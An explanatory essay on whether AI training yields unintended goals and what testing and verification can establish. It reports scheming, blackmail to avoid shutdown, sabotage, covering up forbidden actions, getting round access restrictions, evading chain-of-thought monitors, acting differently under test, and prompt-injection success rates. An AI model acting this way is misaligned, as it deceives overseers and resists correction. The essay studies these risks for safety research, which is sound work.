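*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI whose goals come from a vast space of possible goals. Only a tiny part of that space is compatible with human survival, so without a good reason to expect training to produce goals in that part, one should expect it to produce goals outside it.

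Unintended behaviour can range from a harmless verbal habit to an attempt to seize power. The most careful version of the argument concerns the dangerous end of this range. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is to get gold coins will collect them. A model whose goal is to make as many paperclips or staples as possible, for all time, will also collect them if it understands that it is in training and expects good performance to give it more power later. Carlsmith reasons that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer, like the second model, can have almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward,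 so we should expect training to select a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because training may favour one class of model regardless of how many models each class contains. For example, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten at a Mexican restaurant even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless there is some reason training would avoid them all. He estimates that probability at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human, aware of its own situation, and trained by the standard methods of 2023 on long and varied real-world tasks.

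### How many solutions are unintended

There is good evidence that many solutions fit the training data. Models that differ only in their random seed can perform equally well on a standard test but differently on a harder one. The seven-input network can fit its 64 training rows perfectly in 1.8 × 10^19 ways.

Whether most solutions are unintended depends on how much the developer requires. If the training data leave k yes-or-no requirements open, and each combination of met and unmet requirements counts as one solution, then 1/2^k of the solutions meet them all. That is half for a single requirement and about one in a million for 20.

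Real requirements are seldom fully independent. A model that refuses to explain how to make one poison will usually refuse for another. Some requirements are also loose, since users accept many wordings of a good answer. The claim that a vast space of outcomes makes unintended behaviour likely is therefore safest when the requirements are strict and a model can fail each one separately.

Carlsmith's version of the argument also depends on scheming being worthwhile for the model, and he is unsure that it would be. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts scheming, so its goals might change anyway. Its chance of gaining power later might also be too small, or the wait too long. For example, if behaving well in training doesn't lead to more paperclips, a model whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to earn high reward, and that goal should not be counted.

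### The same reasoning applied to ordinary generalisation

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the inference that a kind of outcome is likely because there are more possible outcomes of that kind. They give a parallel argument with an obviously false conclusion. Networks must compute fairly specific functions to do well on new data, whereas networks that merely memorise their training data can do almost anything on new data. More of the functions that fit the training data therefore fail on new data than succeed, so by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that fail on new data.

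Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get every training problem right. Only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of those functions also gets more than half of the other problems right, a share that Belrose and Pope found too small for their software to compute. Yet in practice, networks trained on this task do generalise.

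Networks can represent the bad functions, and those poisoned with rewards for wrong answers, like the one Scherlis and Belrose studied, do. In an earlier experiment, such networks were nearly perfect on the training images but scored below 53 per cent on test images, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which treats all possible outcomes as equally likely unless there is reason to favour some. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. If we applied it to every orientation in which a die might come to rest, we would predict that dice often land on a corner. They think the hazy argument has the same fault, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" for a network to memorise its training data. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1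 per cent or less.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal that can be counted separately from its behaviour. Suppose a hospital system asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. If it searches through more and more plans, they expect it to find odd ones that fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, even though one might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. They think that describing an AI's goals is a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour, and that the behaviour in the training data is the best guide to those patterns. They accept that this leaves open which pattern will dominate in an unfamiliar situation.

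The addition example shows that it is wrong to count functions as if each were equally likely. It is much weaker evidence that models will behave as intended on inputs unlike their training data, because the unseen sums were of the same kind as the training sums. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models also generalised well to ordinary new questions, but all of them did badly on the harder test.

### Counting parameter settings or programs

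Defenders of the argument, including Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reply in the discussion under the essay that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. They argue for counting parameter settings or programs, because more of these produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A function that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs compute it. A function that takes 60 bits has only 2^40 programs, about a trillion times fewer. Programs for simple solutions that generalise can therefore outnumber programs for complicated ones that memorise, so the count no longer implies that networks fail on new data.

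This fits what researchers have measured about simplicity bias. Whether unintended behaviour is likely then depends on which solution the bias favours among those that generalise, and the intended solution need not be the simplest.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always stood at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin, since both rules had earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The network did not learn any of the vast number of stranger rules that still fitted the new training levels, such as fetching the coin only in layouts that had appeared in training.

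What is counted can change the answer enormously, in either direction. Two hypothetical cases, based on small networks from earlier sections, show this. In the first, the intended function of the seven-input network is the one that random parameters produce most often. In the second, the intended function of the two-input perceptron is "both inputs are 1", and the training data cover only the two cases in which the inputs are equal.

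| | Chance of the intended function, counting functions | Chance of the intended function, counting parameter settings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-input network, 64 training rows | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | at least 1 in 89 |
| Two-input perceptron, 2 training rows | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 |

In the larger network, counting parameter settings improves the odds of the intended function by a factor of at least 10^17. In the perceptron, it worsens them, because each competing function takes up more of the parameter space than the intended one.

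Philosophers know this difficulty from Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which Belrose and Pope cite. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want to know the probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre. The probability is one half if all lengths are equally likely, a quarter if all face areas are, and an eighth if all volumes are. We can only find out which is right by examining the factory or measuring some cubes.

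Carlsmith compares how simplicity and speed affect the chance that training produces a schemer. Simplicity favours schemers, because they can have whichever goal is easiest to encode. He thinks this saves at most about a millionth of a large model's parameters, which is the share each concept would get if a model used 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Speed counts against schemers, because they have to work out that they should play along before they act. If that takes 10 of the 10,000 steps a network can perform in sequence, it uses a thousandth of the available computation. That is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for comfort. He calls the calculation a toy, and the two shares are hard to compare, since a given share of the parameters may matter more or less to training than the same share of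 the computation.

The discussion under the essay ends without agreement. One commenter says that under every reasonable measure, most of the goals that training could produce differ from what people want. Another answers that similar reasoning would rule out chatbots that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training, and such chatbots exist. The dispute is partly about how much error is tolerable. A chatbot can be useful even if it gets many things slightly wrong, but those who fear scheming think a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous in a sufficiently powerful system.

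### Fine-tuning on flawed code

Arguments about measures cannot replace observing what training does. The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

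On a selected set of these questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. It asserted, for example, that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. Betley and colleagues then varied the training data to find the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no reason given | Misaligned in about 20% of answers |
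| Secure code | Normal |
| Flawed code, requested for a computer security class | Normal |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase is present | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

The security class is the most informative of these controls. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but requests that gave a legitimate reason for the code prevented the wider effect. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause that effect. The misaligned model also differed from a "jailbroken" one, which has lost its tendency to refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its review of this research that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

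At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data, one that writes flawed code but otherwise behaves normally, and one that is malicious more generally. Training moved the model some way towards the general one, though most of its answers remained harmless. Later work by Soligo and colleagues shows that a narrow solution exists. According to the same review, they found ways of fine-tuning that avoid the broad effect by penalising KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

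Without such a penalty, the broad effect seems hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

The effect also recurs across models and datasets. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reviews earlier reports of it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and after training on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Training a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. Such an adapter adds the product of a single column and a single row to one of the network's tables of weights, so changing a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights takes 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. Different datasets and models gave much the same broad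 misbehaviour, whereas drawing blindly from all the functions that fit the training data should have given unrelated oddities. Some regular bias must therefore affect which function training finds.

Researchers had not foreseen this bias. Before publication, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and the respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Some questions draw far worse answers than others, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues have since been able to predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning. This helps to predict which questions will draw bad answers, but only once someone knows that the training data are of a kind that causes the effect.

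### A reward that spread goblins

Betley and colleagues chose harmful training data deliberately, whereas OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended behaviour that arose during ordinary product development. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. References to these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

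Most of the mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality by reinforcement learning, with a reward for playful language. An audit found that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

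OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as metaphors about creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Because the reward was never applied to the other responses, it was compatible both with a model that used such metaphors only when asked to be nerdy and with one that used them everywhere, and training produced a model somewhere between the two.

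A feedback loop then probably made things worse. Some of the model's own answers, which mentioned goblins more often than ordinary text does, became examples for later training. OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed its coding agent not to mention them. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

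Every step makes sense in hindsight, but OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward only after it had appeared. To predict it, someone would have had to notice that one reward among many slightly favoured certain words, and then guess that the habit would spread beyond the instructions that triggered it. Counting the possible solutions would not have helped with either.

### Good behaviour that carried over, and good behaviour that did not

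Developers also want good behaviour learned in training to spread to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report on Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in invented scenarios. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

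The team began with the obvious remedy and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI resists temptation. They measured how often the model still misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
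| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. But training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misconduct, on which training against the test scenarios brought little improvement. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

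Training a model on scenarios that resemble the tests can have a narrow effect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer kinds of training instead.

Training on other material also generalised. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training also reduced misbehaviour faster when ordinary chat exercises included descriptions of software tools, even though the model had no use for the tools in those exercises.

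Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from gaps in the safety training, which was almost all chat. On their account, when the model was acting on its own in a dramatic plot, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They do not fully understand why documents worked better than chat, and they call several of the results surprising. They found the best datasets by trying many variants.

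Automated search can do some of that screening. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to reduce ten known failings, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. Existing tests can measure all ten failings, and the search needed such tests to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

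A training method that improves behaviour broadly in one model may do little in another. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved its models' behaviour across a wide range of tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, and that the newer models among them had less room to improve.

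By December, Anthropic's view had become less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the results from May, because Kutasov and colleagues described the methods that worked best out of many, and their first attempt, which looked the most direct, generalised poorly.

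### Why these cases do not settle the probability

Researchers could investigate the causes of all these effects, and several effects recurred when someone repeated the training. This helps prediction, because researchers can measure a recurring effect in one model and expect it in a similar one. It is also evidence against treating training as a random draw from everything that fits the data. But the most natural guide to how far a lesson will spread, similarity to the training examples, was a poor one. Training on flawed code changed models' answers about ruling the world, and practice at refusing to blackmail reduced blackmail less than practice at advising other people did.

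Nobody can calculate from these cases how often training goes wrong. Researchers wrote about them because the results were surprising or useful, and no matching record exists of the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The 20 per cent figure for the model trained on flawed code is the share of its answers that were misaligned, not the chance that an ordinary training run produces a misaligned model. Researchers had also chosen the questions to bring out the effect and the training data to be bad. The low rates in Anthropic's tests may instead understate the risk, since Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out situations outside their tests in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

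Most of the cases also involve something milder than scheming. A model that mentions goblins too often, or says it wants to enslave humanity when asked an idle question, is not hiding anything. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good test results would be weak evidence that a model was not scheming. His estimate is also for models more capable than people, which may have reasons to scheme that earlier models lacked. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

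Carlsmith's 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent differ by a factor of 250, and neither is a measured frequency. Carlsmith says he is "just pulling a number from my gut". His estimate also assumes a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation, while theirs is for future AI systems in general. Most of the gap, though, comes from what each side expects without specific evidence about which solutions training tends to produce. Carlsmith thinks that a possibility with so many routes to it deserves real weight until someone shows why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope think the number of routes is not evidence, and that the starting estimate should be based on networks' record of generalising well.

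## What testing can establish

However likely training is to go wrong in general, a developer can run a finished model on test inputs and look at the results. The developer doesn't need to understand how training arrived at the model's parameters. But users will send the model far more inputs than anyone can try beforehand.

### Why nobody can test every prompt

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Marin 535B-A23B needs about 4.6 × 10^13 operations to read one of them, so the compute used to train it would be enough to read about 54 billion. Most of the 10^5000 prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^1000 sensible prompts. Chatbots also usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get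 an unsafe one the next time.

Developers test a sample of the possible inputs to estimate how often the model fails. The accuracy of the estimate hardly depends on how many possible inputs there are, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A sample can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of uses, and a developer runs n tests drawn independently from those uses. The probability that every test passes is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 100 tests, that is 37 per cent, so a clean result would be no surprise. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

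(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, the chance of all n tests passing would be at most one in twenty.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
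| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Ten thousand clean tests cannot rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses, though the true number may be zero. Ruling out an average of one or more failures per billion uses takes about 3 billion clean tests. Even a model that fails on average once in a billion uses has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next billion.

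Running three billion tests is computationally feasible. For Marin, processing that many 1,000-token prompts would take about 6 per cent of the compute used in training, though generating the answers would add to this. Judging the answers is harder. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, someone has to check 300,000 false alarms.

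### Tests that differ from real use

The rule holds only if the tests come from the same mix of inputs that users will send. Suppose one use in 1,000 is of a kind the tests leave out, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those. The model will then fail 10,000 times in a billion uses, and tests of other kinds will not reveal these failures, however many it passes.

Developers often deliberately test a model on a different mix of cases from the one it meets in real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released in September, includes many tests built around cases that the company's earlier models had handled badly. Such tests help find faults and compare models, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

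Results can also differ sharply between tests of what looks like the same requirement. In one of OpenAI's tests, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In another, it looked for a way round warnings from the computer system itself, such as an "access denied" error, in 19 per cent of attempts. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that the model respects restrictions.

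OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in conditions closer to real use by simulating its work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The model received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the result more informative about use inside the company than outside it, because customers bring different tasks.

Attackers are the hardest users to sample because they change their prompts until something works. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent, averaged over the scenarios. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6 per cent chance. An attacker who finds a working prompt can also publish it, and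 a failure that was very rare in ordinary use may then become common.

### Tests that resemble one another

A developer might produce 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the model treats all the wordings of a scenario alike, these amount to only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Even if the correlation between results from the same scenario is only 0.1, the 10,000 tests estimate a failure rate about as precisely as 900 independent ones.

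### Models that recognise a test

The rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model shows signs that it has recognised it is being tested. They mostly look for these signs in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

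OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, whatever it would do otherwise. If it recognises 41.1 per cent of 10,000 clean tests, the other 5,890 still count, and the bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only 100 tests count and the bound is 3 per cent. If it recognises them all, the clean results put no limit on failures in real use. Even the first case assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample, which they may not be, because dramatic,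 high-stakes scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise.

The measured rates may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI stresses that its measure covers only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests silently, and he expects its successors always to do so unless OpenAI changes course. He is extrapolating, since nobody has a reliable way to count silent recognition.

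A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. OpenAI separately counts what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Carlsmith's schemers would do this on purpose. Tests made from real work, like the simulated coding tasks, should be harder to recognise, but they seldom contain the rare, dangerous situations that developers most want to check.

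### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, although a prompt that gets a safe answer today may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

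1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the mix expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by adding up the log-probabilities the model gives to the tokens of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
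5. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues the pattern:

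| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A test that took one answer from each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024. In one set of experiments, an AI wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In another, 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, preceded multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead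 of a line to the top ten. Expressed as factors, the average errors were:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

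A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error, which was a factor of 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when the team extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method produced them in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

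Some forecasts also showed a high total risk even though no single prompt was very risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

The method is fragile because the forecast rests on ten prompts, and another sample could give a different line. The largest extrapolation tested was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their results do not cover attackers who adapt. Finally, the line can only continue a trend visible in the sample. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave only after a trigger phrase could have shown no trend on prompts without the phrase.

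### Estimating chances as low as one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce one specified output, given an exact description of how its inputs arise. They used language models with one, two or four layers and inputs made of random tokens, such as English words in no sensible order. The specified output was a particular token, counted as produced when the model ranked it most likely. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then estimated those probabilities from 65,536 runs, in most cases too few to see the token even once.

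Importance sampling methods deliberately draw inputs that are likely to produce the output, then correct for this bias. Each success is weighted by P/Q, where P is the input's probability under the original distribution and Q is its probability under the altered distribution from which the inputs are drawn. Suppose an output needs a combination of words that occurs once in 100 million inputs, and the altered distribution makes that combination a million times more common. About 655 of the 65,536 runs then succeed. Each counts as one millionth of a success, so the estimate is 655 / (65,536 × 1,000,000), or about one in 100 million.

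The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, can estimate how often an output occurs even if no run has produced it. Its main version splits the numbers in the network's last layer into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the output.

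Both families of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate. But importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that cause the output, so it is likely to miss a well-hidden trigger. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it needs no such search, although it relies on an independence assumption that may be false. They hope that developers could one day train a model to lower the estimated chance of a bad output.

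*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance of a very rare output by splitting it into a chain of more common events, using a score for how close an input comes to producing that output. If one input in ten reaches the first level of the score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through nine levels, the final chance is one in a billion. Each step is common enough to measure, provided one can keep generating inputs that have reached the previous level. The target is again a single token, whereas dangerous advice can take countless forms. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of what users will ask, either, so these methods are still far from giving a failure rate for a chatbot.

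### A test result belongs to one model

Retraining changes a model's parameters and therefore the function it computes, so the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled well. Even a second training run with the same recipe can produce a model that matches the first on every standard score but behaves differently on other inputs. A bound of 3/n on the old model's failure rate therefore does not apply to the new model.

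Test results can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of several variants of the model before its release on 17 November 2026. One benchmark consisted of requests for help with evading biological screening. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests even with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. The variants shared the same underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so a result can reverse without a new pretraining run.

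Repeating the old tests on the new model is necessary but may not be enough. If a developer has trained the model on the test questions, or kept adjusting it until it passed, the questions no longer represent situations new to the model. Even without such training or adjustment, choosing a model because it passed can mislead. Among 100 candidate models that all have a failure rate of 3/n, about five will pass n tests by luck, and a developer who releases one of those five has learned nothing about its safety from the clean result. OpenAI wrote the test with the blocked command only after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, which avoids the problem for that model but not for a successor trained with the test in mind.

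## Proving properties and reading the parameters

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the goal as

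for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where f is the function the network computes, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property the output must have. A program that attempts such a proof, called a verifier, usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Unlike a bound from sampling, the result then holds however users choose their inputs, as long as those inputs belong to X.

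### Splitting a network into cases

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a very small network as an example. It has one input x, two hidden units and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

where ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we want to prove that for every input from −1 to 1, the output is within 0.1 of the input. There are infinitely many such inputs, but each unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving zero. That leaves four cases:

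| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x above 0 | x − 0 = x |
| Off | On | x below 0 | 0 − (−x) = x |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 = x |
| On | On | None, because x and −x cannot both be positive | |

The output equals the input in every case, so the property holds. Within each case the network only multiplies and adds, which makes it easy to analyse.

A network with n units has up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300-unit networks that Katz and colleagues worked on. Many combinations are contradictory, as "on, on" is here. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the number of possible cases that depends on the number of inputs. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is w^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of w units each. The 300-unit networks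 have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so their limit is about 50^30, or 10^51. That is far fewer than 2^300 but still too many to check one by one.

Checking every input is sometimes easier than checking every case. The seven-input network from earlier sections has 80 hidden units and up to 2^80 cases, but only 128 possible inputs. Running it on all 128 proves or disproves any claim about its outputs. A language model has too many units for us to check every case, and too many possible prompts for us to check every input.

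### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone given a solution can check it quickly. Here the solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. "Quickly" and "fast" mean the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

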